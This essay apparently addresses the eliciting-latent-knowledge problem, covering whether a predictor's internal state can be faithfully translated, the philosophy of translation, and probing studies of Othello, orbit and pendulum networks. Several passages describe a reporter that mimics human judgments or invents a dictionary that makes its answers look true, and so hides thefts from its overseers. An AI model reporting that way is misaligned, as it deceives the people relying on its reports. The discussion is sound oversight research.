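The same freedom exists for a predictor. A feature that is active when the diamond is present could stand for the diamond, for a stage of it, or for the region of space it fills. The vault owner can ignore this, because the adjustments cancel out and "the diamond is in the vault" gets the same answer each time. Quine also believed that two complete schemes of translation could fit all the evidence and still disagree about whole sentences. An owner couldn't ignore that. But the rabbit example doesn't establish it, and convincing examples are hard to find. (Wentworth and Lorell's natural latents are partly a reply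 to Quine, since they pick out some candidates over others.)

In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), Quine asked whether every theory has a rival that contradicts it but fits exactly the same observations. One way to produce such a rival is to swap "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook. The new book contradicts the old one, but most people would say it contains the same theory with two labels swapped. Quine wanted to know whether there are always rivals that no redefinition could turn back into the original, and he left the question open.

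*Quine's Underdetermination Thesis* (Johannesson, 2022) shows that many theories have a rival that makes the same observable predictions but can't be translated into the original. The original theory, T, must be consistent, have axioms that a computer can list, and posit infinitely many unobservable things, such as numbers. Johannesson renames T's numbers "numbers*" and adds that the old "numbers" don't exist, so the new theory contradicts T. He then adds ordinary arithmetic for a third kind of thing, "numbers**", along with the claim that no number** encodes a proof of a contradiction in the theory built so far. None of this changes any observable prediction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency, and a corollary of that theorem implies that the enlarged theory can't be translated into T.

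The result is less of a problem for the vault than it sounds, because translation fails in only one direction. The enlarged theory includes a renamed copy of T, so if people hold T and the predictor embodies the enlarged theory, every human claim has a counterpart. The only claim left untranslated concerns the consistency of some axioms and has nothing to do with diamonds. Johannesson anticipates the objection that this extra part is idle, and points out that one can make the theory's other claims conditional on it, so that nobody can simply delete it. That answers the objection, but it doesn't make the example more relevant to the vault's owner.

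A clash between theories also wouldn't rule out a faithful translator, because the translator reports what the predictor's model implies, whether or not that implication is true. A predictor built on Bohmian mechanics might contain an answer about where the helium nucleus came from, while one built on the standard theory contained none. Their faithful translators would then give different reports, even though the predictors' forecasts never differ.

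### Whether a wholly alien scheme makes sense

The worry about alien ontologies assumes that a predictor could describe the world successfully in terms that nobody could translate. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) argues that this assumption makes no sense when the failure of translation is total. He identifies a conceptual scheme with a language, or a set of languages that can be translated into one another. A wholly alien scheme would then be a language with no significant part that we could translate, and Davidson asks what reason we would have to call it a language.

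Philosophers usually reply with one of two metaphors. In the first, a scheme organises the world or our experience of it. Davidson answers that organising requires several things to organise. A person can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and not its contents. Anyone who sorts the same things as we do already has a language much like ours. In the second metaphor, a scheme fits or predicts experience. Davidson replies that fitting all possible evidence is just being true, so the alien scheme would have to be largely true yet impossible to translate. But to state when a foreign sentence is true, we have to use a sentence of our own that translates it, so he thinks we cannot understand truth, as applied to a language, independently of translation.

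Partial failure is easier to understand, because the parts that do translate provide a background. Davidson's example is a friend who sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar two-masted boat. The friend may have misjudged where the smaller mast is, or may use the word differently. We can choose between these explanations only because we agree with the friend about nearly everything else. An interpreter must therefore start by assuming that the speaker is right about most things, a policy Davidson calls charity. Even then, he argues, no principle always determines whether two people differ in their beliefs or in their concepts.

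Davidson's argument helps explain why the repairs above can be stated in English. Relativity, phlogiston chemistry and quantum mechanics are among the human theories most foreign to everyday thought, yet a few sentences of English are enough to explain where each question goes wrong. He mentions simultaneity as a conceptual change that a single language can describe.

However, Davidson's argument is about speakers, and a predictor can succeed without anyone interpreting it. Its forecasts come out as video, which anyone can compare with what the camera later records. So it makes sense to say that a predictor forecasts well and nobody can translate its state, even if it makes no sense to say that something is true and nobody can translate it. Davidson's step from fitting the evidence to being true works for sentences and theories, but it doesn't apply to every mechanism that predicts well.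 In the nineteenth century engineers built brass machines that forecast the tides, and the gears in them were neither true nor false.

Davidson's defenders could accept this and reply that a state which isn't a language contains no alien ontology either, only machinery. This is a good reply, but it raises a problem for the idea of a faithful translator, which is supposed to say what the predictor's own model implies. Machinery implies nothing until someone interprets it, so if the defenders are right, the definition of a faithful translator is incomplete until it specifies what makes one interpretation of the state the correct one. Christiano and colleagues concede much the same thing in a footnote, where they say they don't know how to specify the map from the predictor's model to reality.

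The principle of charity won't settle the translation, at least in the cases the owner cares about. An interpreter who assumes that the predictor agrees with people about nearly everything will read its state as "the diamond is safe" whenever people think it is, which is what a human simulator reports. Davidson allows for explicable error, but in a well-hidden theft it is people who are mistaken, and the interpreter can't see that.

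Going through intermediaries does not obviously help either. Davidson considers a case in which Saturnian speakers can translate Plutonian, but English speakers can translate only Saturnian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnian was translating Plutonian and not doing something else. An owner who relied on a chain of AI reporters, each reading a slightly stranger model than the last, would have the same difficulty with every link after the first.

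### Alien languages and alien contents

Matti Eklund's book *Alien Structure* (2024) defends the possibility of languages far stranger than any Davidson discusses in detail. In Eklund (2024), *Three Kinds of Alienness*, a language is alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of resources, such as new categories of expression or new ways of combining them. Odd vocabulary or grammar doesn't count. Eklund notes in IAI's *The metaphysics of talking to aliens* that even Borges's fictional language with no word for the moon, only a verb "to moon", stays within familiar categories. The book's short argument that alien languages are possible, as given in Mahant's (2025) review, also titled *Alien Structure*, is that it would be a miracle if the languages we know included every possible kind.

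This makes it plausible that a predictor's state could have a structure unlike that of any human sentence. It is less clear whether it follows that people couldn't say what the state represents. Suppose angels use the word "flurg" for something alien. An English speaker could stipulate that "F" refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. Eklund accepts that this describes the alien thing but denies that it presents the thing as the angels' language does. Richardson (2026), in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, argues that people could carry the structure across as well, by mapping the parts of the alien expression onto parts of a new human one. A language is alien if directly understanding it takes mental resources that understanding human languages doesn't use. On Richardson's view, human language can represent anything that any language can, including an alien one.

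Engineers already do something like this when they number the features in a network. "Feature 4,017 is active" is a true English sentence that refers to the right thing, but the owner learns nothing about the diamond from it. If Richardson is right, a human language can in principle express every state, and the owner's problem is a lack of understanding. This seems to describe the vault problem better than Eklund's view does, since the owner wants to know what happened and doesn't care whether the wording mirrors the structure of reality.

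Mahant also raises the opposite worry, that beings could produce ordinary English sentences and mean something alien by them, and nobody could tell from the sentences alone. Mahant reports that Dever and Cappelen (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, propose that the contents of AI outputs may be alien in this sense. (Metasemantics is the study of what makes expressions mean what they do.) If so, a reporter's answer "yes, the diamond is safe" could be true on the reporter's meaning and false on the owner's. Training on human labels ties the two meanings together only in cases that people can label.

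### Interpretations that make any answer true

Richardson uses the letter "A" to show the risk of reading structure off a state. He lets the crossbar stand for Socrates, the upside-down V for wisdom, and the join between them for Socrates being wise. The letter then has the same structure as the sentence "Socrates is wise", but only because Richardson chose the mapping with that sentence already in mind.

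Suppose a predictor has N possible states, and a reporter can interpret "the diamond is in the vault" by sorting those states into true and false in any way. There are 2^N such interpretations. If the owner has labelled 300 situations, each corresponding to a different state, then 2^(N−300) interpretations fit every label. For any unlabelled state, exactly half of these make the sentence true and half make it false. Without some restriction on the interpretations, the labels therefore provide no information about new cases.

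Requiring the answers to be logically consistent doesn't restrict them much. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. The interpretation can be about any objects, including the numbers in a network, as long as there are enough of them. Hilary Putnam used results like this to argue that a theory that passes every possible test can always be interpreted as true. A reporter could work out what a person would say and then construct a dictionary that makes those answers true of the predictor's state. In a narrow sense it would be translating honestly, because every answer would be true according to its dictionary, but it would miss every theft that a human simulator misses.

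The theorem of Sutter and colleagues raises a version of this worry for methods that intervene on a network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) examines what the theorem means for the idea that a network implements one algorithm and not another. Experimenters can respond by restricting which translations they allow. *Parasite Features* (2026) sets out the strictest version of the test, which requires some actual set of neurons to behave as the algorithm's variable does under every swap. Looser versions allow linear combinations of neurons, or arbitrary functions of them.

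The choice of version can change the findings. Sutter and colleagues repeated earlier experiments on a task in which a network sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With the original restricted maps, the network's first layer was easier to match to the proposed algorithms than later layers were. That difference vanished with more flexible maps, so the apparent evidence about where the network did the computation was partly a product of the maps.

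Sensible ways to narrow the choice include preferring short dictionaries or features that affect the forecasts. History can also help. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846, and an engineer with a full record of training could check what data a feature first responded to. The counting argument shows that labels alone can't pick out the right interpretation, but it isn't evidence that all interpretations are equally good. Children learn the word "cup" from five examples, even though those examples fit many other meanings too. But nobody has given a reason to think that the preferences that help children learn "cup" would also pick out the right interpretation of a predictor when the question is about a theft nobody understands.

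### Stretching a concept to new cases

A perfect interpretation of a word in familiar cases may not settle how it applies in strange ones. Until 1863, people didn't know that what they called "jade" was two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. An owner in 1763 might ask whether the lump of jade is still in the vault after some process has turned it from jadeite into nephrite. Nothing the owner has said distinguishes the two minerals. Later speakers kept "jade" for both, but they could have reserved it for one, and the sensible choice depended on what they wanted jade for.

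A group of alignment researchers has generalised the point, arguing that when people meet something their concepts don't fit, they adjust the concepts, and that their goals determine which adjustment they choose. One of the researchers was at a paragliding event that sorted pilots into licensed and unlicensed. A very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers easily fitted the pilot in, but they had several reasonable ways to do it and chose one that suited their purposes. If this is typical, a reporter trained only on neutral questions, such as where the diamond is, lacks the information needed to extend human concepts as people would.

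The researchers try to sharpen this by supposing a method that turns labelled easy cases into a reporter that never outputs yes when the truth is no, and that outputs yes in at least one case outside the easy set. The new cases could then join the easy set, and the method could run again. If some further improvement were always available, the process could stop only when the reporter was right about everything. A finite list of answers about neutral facts would then have determined how people's values lead them to extend their concepts, which the researchers find not credible. They don't claim a proof of impossibility, and they haven't shown that the repeated process would ever stop.

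Commenters raised several objections to the argument when it was published. One was that repeating a procedure can't add information to the original labels, so if the labels don't determine the strange cases, no number of rounds will. The researchers mostly agree. They present the repetition as an absurd consequence of the two guarantees, not as a plan, and say the open question is how much the labels determine. Another commenter pointed out that the guarantee against false yeses has to be perfect. If each round has one chance in 1,024 of adding a wrong label, the probability that 2¹⁹ rounds add none is about 10⁻²²².

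A more damaging objection is that the argument changes which cases it covers. It starts with only those where the question has a definite answer, but ends with cases where the question's meaning is in doubt, and it is no surprise that a reporter can't resolve those from neutral labels. A related suggestion is to let the reporter answer "ambiguous" in such cases. A planner trying to keep the diamond safe could then choose only plans whose outcomes are clear, and nobody would need to settle the ambiguous cases.

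The researchers answer that knowing when to say "ambiguous" also depends on values. They imagine robotic surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its molecules now have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth. Moving or rotating a dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond, so the reporter can't use a rule about geometry to recognize when "healthy" has stopped meaning what the owner cares about. *Constituting What Counts* proposes, partly for accountability, that people should decide which lasting objects there are, while machines infer the events that happen to them. That would work for the ship, where the owner can pick a rule about planks. It would help less with the dog, because an owner who has never heard of molecular handedness doesn't know there is anything to decide.

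The dog example gives a good reason not to trust a reporter's answers to questions that use the word "healthy". It is weaker evidence about questions in general, because "will the dog be able to digest its food?" has a definite answer that doesn't require stretching any concepts or knowing anyone's values. ARC's restriction to unambiguous questions is meant to select questions like this one, but the owner still has to think of asking it.

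## What trained predictors keep, what they discard, and how this is tested

When a question has a definite answer, researchers can look for that answer in a trained network's state. They have done this with networks trained on board games, simulated orbits and videos of pendulums, where they already know the right answers. Some published results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the experiments measure different things.

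### Proving that a translator exists, or that it doesn't

Producing a translator is enough to show that one exists. If a program reads a network's state and answers correctly in thousands of situations that weren't used to build it, then the state determines the answer in nearly all situations of that kind.

It is much harder to show that no translator exists, because this takes two situations that produce the same state but have different answers. When a state consists of real numbers, exact matches hardly ever turn up, and Nikolaou and colleagues found none in billions of comparisons between language model states. In practice, the claim has to be that two states differ too little to matter. Suppose the states for a safe diamond and a stolen one are a distance δ apart, and noise with standard deviation σ blurs them both. If the two situations are equally likely, the best possible reader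 is wrong with probability

Φ(−δ/2σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If δ is ten times σ, the reader makes about three mistakes in ten million. If δ is a tenth of σ, it is wrong 48% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing. But a network running on a computer has very little noise of its own, so somebody has to choose σ. It could be the hardware's rounding error, or it could be the size of change that makes no noticeable difference to the forecast. The same two states might count as different by the first standard and identical by the second.

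A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either. The probe might be too simple, have too little training data, or target the wrong quantity. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) includes a case where the information was certainly present. In its simulation of a turbulent gas, the total internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the grid, and pressure is one of the input variables. A linear probe, which computes a weighted sum, could therefore read the energy almost perfectly from the raw input with the right weights. The paper's trained probe reached a correlation of only 0.32 on new simulations. It had a separate weight for every variable in every grid cell, and probably too few examples to set them all.

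### Probes that do the work themselves

Success can also be misleading. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour, so anyone with the list of moves can work out the board position.

Suppose a network reads the list of moves in an Othello game, and a probe predicts the board from the network's state. A probe of unlimited size could recover the moves from the state and use the rules to work out every board correctly. It could do the same with an untrained network that has random weights, so its success wouldn't show that a network has a counterpart for the board.

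Researchers usually allow only simple probes, often linear ones, so that the probe can't compute much itself. This amounts to measuring usable information with a small family of readers. They also train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, to see how well it does without a trained network.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check in 2019, called a control task. Suppose a probe reads parts of speech from a language model. The experimenter gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cup" might always have label 7, and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The language model has no information about the random labels, so a probe that learns them must have memorised them. A trustworthy probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones.

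Control tasks are better at detecting probes that memorise labels than probes that compute the answer themselves. The oversized Othello probe would pass, because it could use the rules of Othello to work out every board, but those rules wouldn't help it predict random labels.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by altering part of its state and observing the output. These tests also need limits on the map between the state and the proposed feature, because Sutter and colleagues found perfect matches even in networks with random weights. Testing the map on new material helps. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match did not hold. Allowing only linear maps also helps, but it isn't always enough. Their linear map sometimes matched the proposed algorithm more often than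 the network got the task right, which suggests that the map had learned part of the task.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello became a standard test case after Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from the moves so far (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). They gave the network no rules and no description of the board. They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Nonlinear probes did well and linear ones did badly, so they concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

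Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on the same network to classify each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right on up to 99.6% of squares. Linear probes for black and white reached at most about 75%, and linear probes on a network with random weights reached at most 37%.

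The arithmetic explains why one set of labels worked and the other didn't. For a given disc, let m be +1 if it is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours". Let t be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If c is +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, then

c = m × t

A linear probe can add m and t with fixed weights, but it can't multiply them. A weight on m that gives the right colour on black's turns gives the wrong one on white's. The 75% is also about what a probe would score if it could identify empty squares but was right about colours only half the time. The game starts with four discs and each move adds one, so about 54% of squares are full on average over a game. Getting all the empty squares and half of the others right gives about 73%.

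The early linear probes failed even though the information was there in a very simple form. Translating it into disc colours requires knowing only whose turn it is. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, point out that "mine" and "yours" are the more natural choice because the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. Human players also think this way, so the variable was unexpected but hardly alien. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) strengthened the case that such networks learn the board. Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards.

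Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these features. To turn one of the opponent's discs into one of the player's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction to the state at every layer. They then took the network's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves missing. Adding the direction reduced the average from 2.72 errors, when the network was still predicting moves for the original board, to 0.10. When they erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction, the average fell from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

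This is strong evidence for a counterpart in the full sense, because the network uses the feature as well as storing it. But the feature doesn't fully explain the network's forecasts. From about the middle of the game, the network often finds the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes can read the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has shortcuts for the endgame, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the board features still changes the predicted moves at that stage, so the network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts. A reporter that reads the board would therefore read something the network uses, but perhaps not everything that produced a particular forecast.

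### Boards with the same legal moves

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict Othello moves, then tested how they generalised when trained on a new task. They argue that if a network has learned that the board is what matters, it should treat two games alike when they have reached the same board, and it should be able to distinguish between different boards.

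To measure this, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. They fine-tuned a network, meaning that they continued its training, on 100 labelled sequences of moves, and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 random labellings and calculated two scores:

respecting the board = P(same prediction | same board)

distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

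A network needs to do well on both scores. One that always predicted 1 would give matching predictions for sequences that reach the same board, but it would never distinguish different boards. One that guessed separately for each sequence would distinguish boards but give inconsistent predictions for the same board. Two different boards get the same random label half the time, so even an ideal learner would give them matching predictions half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescaled both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. All the sequences came from 210 openings that used the same ten moves in different orders, so a network couldn't do well just by checking which moves had appeared.

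The table compares networks first trained to predict Othello moves with networks that started the labelling task from random weights. The four designs other than the transformer process a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward.

| Network | Respecting the board, untrained | Respecting the board, pretrained | Distinguishing boards, untrained | Distinguishing boards, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
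| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

In the other four designs, pretraining made the networks better at respecting the board but worse at distinguishing boards. The untrained networks distinguished boards well partly because their predictions were scattered, even for a single board. Pretraining made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards without making it better at respecting the board. If a score of 1 means that predictions match on half the pairs of different boards, and 0 means that they match on all of them, the pretrained transformer's predictions matched on about 69% of pairs and the untrained transformer's on about 58%.

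Vafa and colleagues suspected that the pretrained networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves, which were all the networks had originally been trained to predict at each step. Different boards can allow exactly the same moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing such boards, compared with 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. All five network designs scored lower when the legal moves were the same. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the whole board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

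This looks like the kind of loss that would leave a reporter with nothing to read. But a good forecaster can't usually afford to merge such boards for good. Vafa and colleagues also used a simpler world, in which an agent stands at one of five positions in a row and can step left, step right or stay put. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same three moves. From position 3 the agent can step left twice, but from position 2 the second step would take it off the end. A network that carries only a summary forward has to keep these positions apart to predict what is legal two moves later. (Shalizi and Crutchfield made this point about forecasts of different lengths.)

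A transformer can look back at the whole list of moves at every step, so in principle the numbers it computes at one step need only serve the next move. However, Nanda and colleagues read almost the entire board from the state of a similar transformer at a single step, so the network was not discarding the rest of the board.

Other results from Vafa and colleagues suggest that the pretrained transformer keeps the information. They fine-tuned networks to answer real questions about the board. On whether it held more black discs or more white ones, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the untrained one. On whether black had more discs in the top half or the bottom half, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%. Increasing the number of labelled sequences from 100 to 500 also raised the pretrained transformer's score for distinguishing boards from 0.624 to 0.853,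 although its score for respecting the board fell to 0.578.

Most likely, the state contains the differences between boards, but they have little influence on what the network learns from a few labels. This makes it less likely that a few labelled examples will turn a predictor into a faithful translator, but it is poor evidence that no such translator exists.

### Orbits and forces

The best-known result from Vafa and colleagues concerns planets. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions over time. Its forecasts were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.) They wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation,

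F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them.

They fine-tuned the network to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values as labels, and its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of other systems. To see what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the numbers. They did this for five samples of "galaxies" and got a different nonsensical formula each time. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they gave a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law in all five samples.

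The five formulas were all fitted to predictions from one fine-tuned network, and each "galaxy" was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set. Getting a different formula from each draw suggests that no short formula fitted the predictions well, but it doesn't show that the network followed five different laws.

A planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, because a heavier planet is pulled more strongly but is harder to move by the same proportion. The size of the force does depend on that mass, so positions alone were not enough to determine it in this part of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two labelled forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, from which a network could in principle work out the missing constant. They also pretrained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose masses can be inferred from their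 motions. Symbolic regression then gave F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, so the missing mass can't be the full explanation.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighbouring positions were unrelated until training. In the released network, Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover a bin's coordinate from its vector with an R² of only 0.86. They argue that a network with such a poor map of space can't compute distances reliably, although they accept that it might store a better map in nonlinear form. The forecasts were so accurate that the network must have had some accurate record of position.

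They then trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates instead of bins, adding a little noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up over a long forecast. What these networks represented depended on how far back they could look. Newton's laws give the next position from the last two:

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

Here r is the planet's position relative to the star, M is the star's mass, and the last term is the acceleration due to gravity multiplied by the square of the time step. In a transformer that could see only two positions, linear probes recovered the force from the internal state with an R² of about 0.999, but the size, shape and direction of the orbit's ellipse with only about 0.9. In one that could see 100 positions, probes recovered the force with only about 0.9 and the ellipse with about 0.998. This second transformer had apparently learned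 to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, much as Kepler did before Newton.

The ellipse-fitting network had a weaker counterpart for force but made better long-range forecasts, because averaging over many positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Anyone who can read the planet's position from the network can still recover the force by calculating r and then 1/r², because all these orbits had the same central mass. A translator for this network needs to do that calculation, which a linear probe can't.

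### Reading a network without changing it

Internò and colleagues object for a different reason: fine-tuning can destroy what it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, but froze it after pretraining and trained only a linear probe on its state. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's estimates of the force correlated at 0.91 with the true values. After they fine-tuned the whole network as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning only the last layer gave 0.65, and a linear probe on the raw positions gave 0.45.

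Internò and colleagues also examined how fine-tuning changed the network internally. The fine-tuning data contained only stars of one mass, whereas the original training covered a wide range. In the parts of the network that changed most, speed and distance became harder to read after fine-tuning, while mass stayed as readable as before. The researchers conclude that the network adapted to the narrow data by discarding quantities it needed elsewhere.

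Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. In a simulation of exploding stars, none of the networks forecast well, and estimates of the gas's internal energy from probes on their frozen states had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, and the average error fell from 140% to 18%. The fine-tuned network had learned to estimate the energy during the fine-tuning itself.

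The frozen readings have substantial errors. A correlation of 0.91 accounts for about 83% of the variation, and the average error in the force was 24.5%. When Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the probe's output, they got a 1/r² term plus a leftover term that depended on distance and the star's mass, so the result only approximated Newton's law. A high correlation also doesn't show that the network uses force to make its forecasts, because force varies with distance and a probe might do well by reading features that mainly track distance. For this reason, the interventions on Othello networks are stronger evidence.

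The two teams' findings are compatible, because a network can contain a quantity that fine-tuning fails to bring out. Their disagreement still matters for building a reporter. If developers train the reporter as a second output of the predictor and let that training alter the shared computation, it could damage the information the reporter needs, or teach the network to produce plausible answers that its forecasts never relied on. Freezing the predictor avoids both problems, but the reporter must then extract the information from whatever form the predictor left it in.

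### Variables without names

In the Othello and orbit experiments, researchers knew which quantities to look for. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, since they found forces and ellipses by testing for them. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) instead trained a network to derive its own variables from videos of moving objects.

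The network compressed two consecutive frames into a shorter list of numbers and used the list to predict the next two frames. Chen and colleagues then estimated how many independent quantities the list contained. If points fill a space of d dimensions evenly, the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ, so doubling the distance in four dimensions gives 16 times as many neighbours. For a double pendulum, which has one arm hanging from the end of another, the estimate was 4.7. The correct number is four, an angle and a speed of rotation for each arm. A second network then compressed the list to four numbers.

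According to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' university, two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms and the other two "remain a mystery." The team compared those two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but found no perfect match. Each time the team restarted the system, it produced different variables, but always the same number of them. Because the system predicted the videos well, the team was confident that its four variables were a valid description of the pendulum.

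This is probably the closest thing to an alien ontology in these experiments, but variables that researchers have failed to name one by one may still be translatable as a set. Suppose a system describes a pendulum with angle θ and speed ω (in suitable units) by the numbers u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω. Neither is a standard physical quantity, but θ is just (u + v)/2 and ω is (u − v)/2. Any reversible mixture of the familiar variables, even a much more tangled one, would forecast equally well, so training doesn't favour the versions people have names for.

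Chen and colleagues also tested this by training a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four unnamed variables together, using labels for 30% of the data. Its typical errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and about 90 and 130 degrees per second for the two speeds. This translation is rough, especially for the speeds, but much more accurate than the one they got from four numbers extracted by a standard linear method. Two consecutive frames show both where the arms are and how fast they are turning, so a more accurate translation should exist to the extent that the variables can reproduce the video.

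Later work made such variables easier to use without naming them. In the original system, they could jump abruptly from one frame to the next, which made calculus impossible. Huang, Cho and Chen (2024), in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos*, added a training penalty for large jumps and another that stopped all the values from collapsing into a small region. They could then learn an equation for how the variables V change over time,

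dV/dt = F(V)

and analyse it in the usual ways. Solving F(V) = 0 gave the states in which nothing moves. The behaviour near those states gave the frequency of small swings, and starting the double pendulum from two nearly identical states showed that its motion was chaotic.

Huang and colleagues could also convert a state back into an image, so a person could look at the image of a resting state and recognise a pendulum hanging straight down without understanding the individual variables. But the method shows only what affects the image, so it wouldn't reveal that a diamond had been swapped for a perfect fake, even if one of the variables recorded the swap.

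## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same concepts

Each time Chen and colleagues restarted the program that modeled their pendulum, it produced a different set of four variables. A translator built for one run would fail on the next, although both runs described the same pendulum. A faithful translator probably exists for most capable predictors if they usually arrive at the same description of the world and that description includes human concepts. There is less reason to expect one if the description leaves those concepts out, or if the predictors agree only in part.

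### Counting shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in design, goals and kinds of data. The name refers to Plato, who compared the things people perceive to shadows of a truer reality.

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, but the lists from two networks may differ in length and in what each number means, so nobody can compare them directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network places close together. For each item i, take its k nearest neighbours in network A and its k nearest in network B, and count how many appear in both sets:

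overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Suppose a vision model and a language model are compared on five captioned photographs, of a cat, a dog, a wolf, a car and a van, using each item's two nearest neighbours (k = 2). The vision model places the dog's photograph nearest to the wolf and the cat. The language model places the dog's caption nearest to the cat and the car. They share one neighbour out of two, so the dog scores 0.5. If the other four items score 0.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, the average overlap is 0.7. That is only 0.2 above chance, because random neighbours among n items would overlap by k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 for five items. For 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.01.

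Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks were more alike. They then used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia to compare vision models with language models trained only on text. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for a caption matched the vision models' nearest neighbours for the photograph. The overlap was modest. One typical pair of models scored 0.135, which means that a photograph and its caption shared, on average, between one and two of their ten nearest neighbours.

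One proposed reason for convergence is that every extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer options. Grimm and colleagues proved something similar about planning models. Another proposed reason is that larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and so to end up at the same one. Huh and colleagues also note that networks with different sensors may never fully agree, because touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. Networks with the same sensor could agree completely and still lack a human concept, as two predictors of the colliding balls would if both left out the scratch.

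### Agreement by chance

Neighbour overlap ignores how far apart items are. A common alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the whole arrangement. For each network, it lists how similar the representations of every pair of items are, then measures, roughly, the correlation between the two lists.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that such scores rise with network size for reasons unrelated to what the networks learned. A network that uses more numbers per item than there are items can easily make every item about equally different from every other, and two unrelated networks that both do this look similar. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 32 layers and the other has 24, there are 768 chances for a match by luck.

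To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues gave each image a random caption, repeated the entire comparison, including the choice of the best layers, and did this many times. They set a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescaled the real score so that the threshold counts as zero:

corrected score = (raw score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as before. CKA's correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

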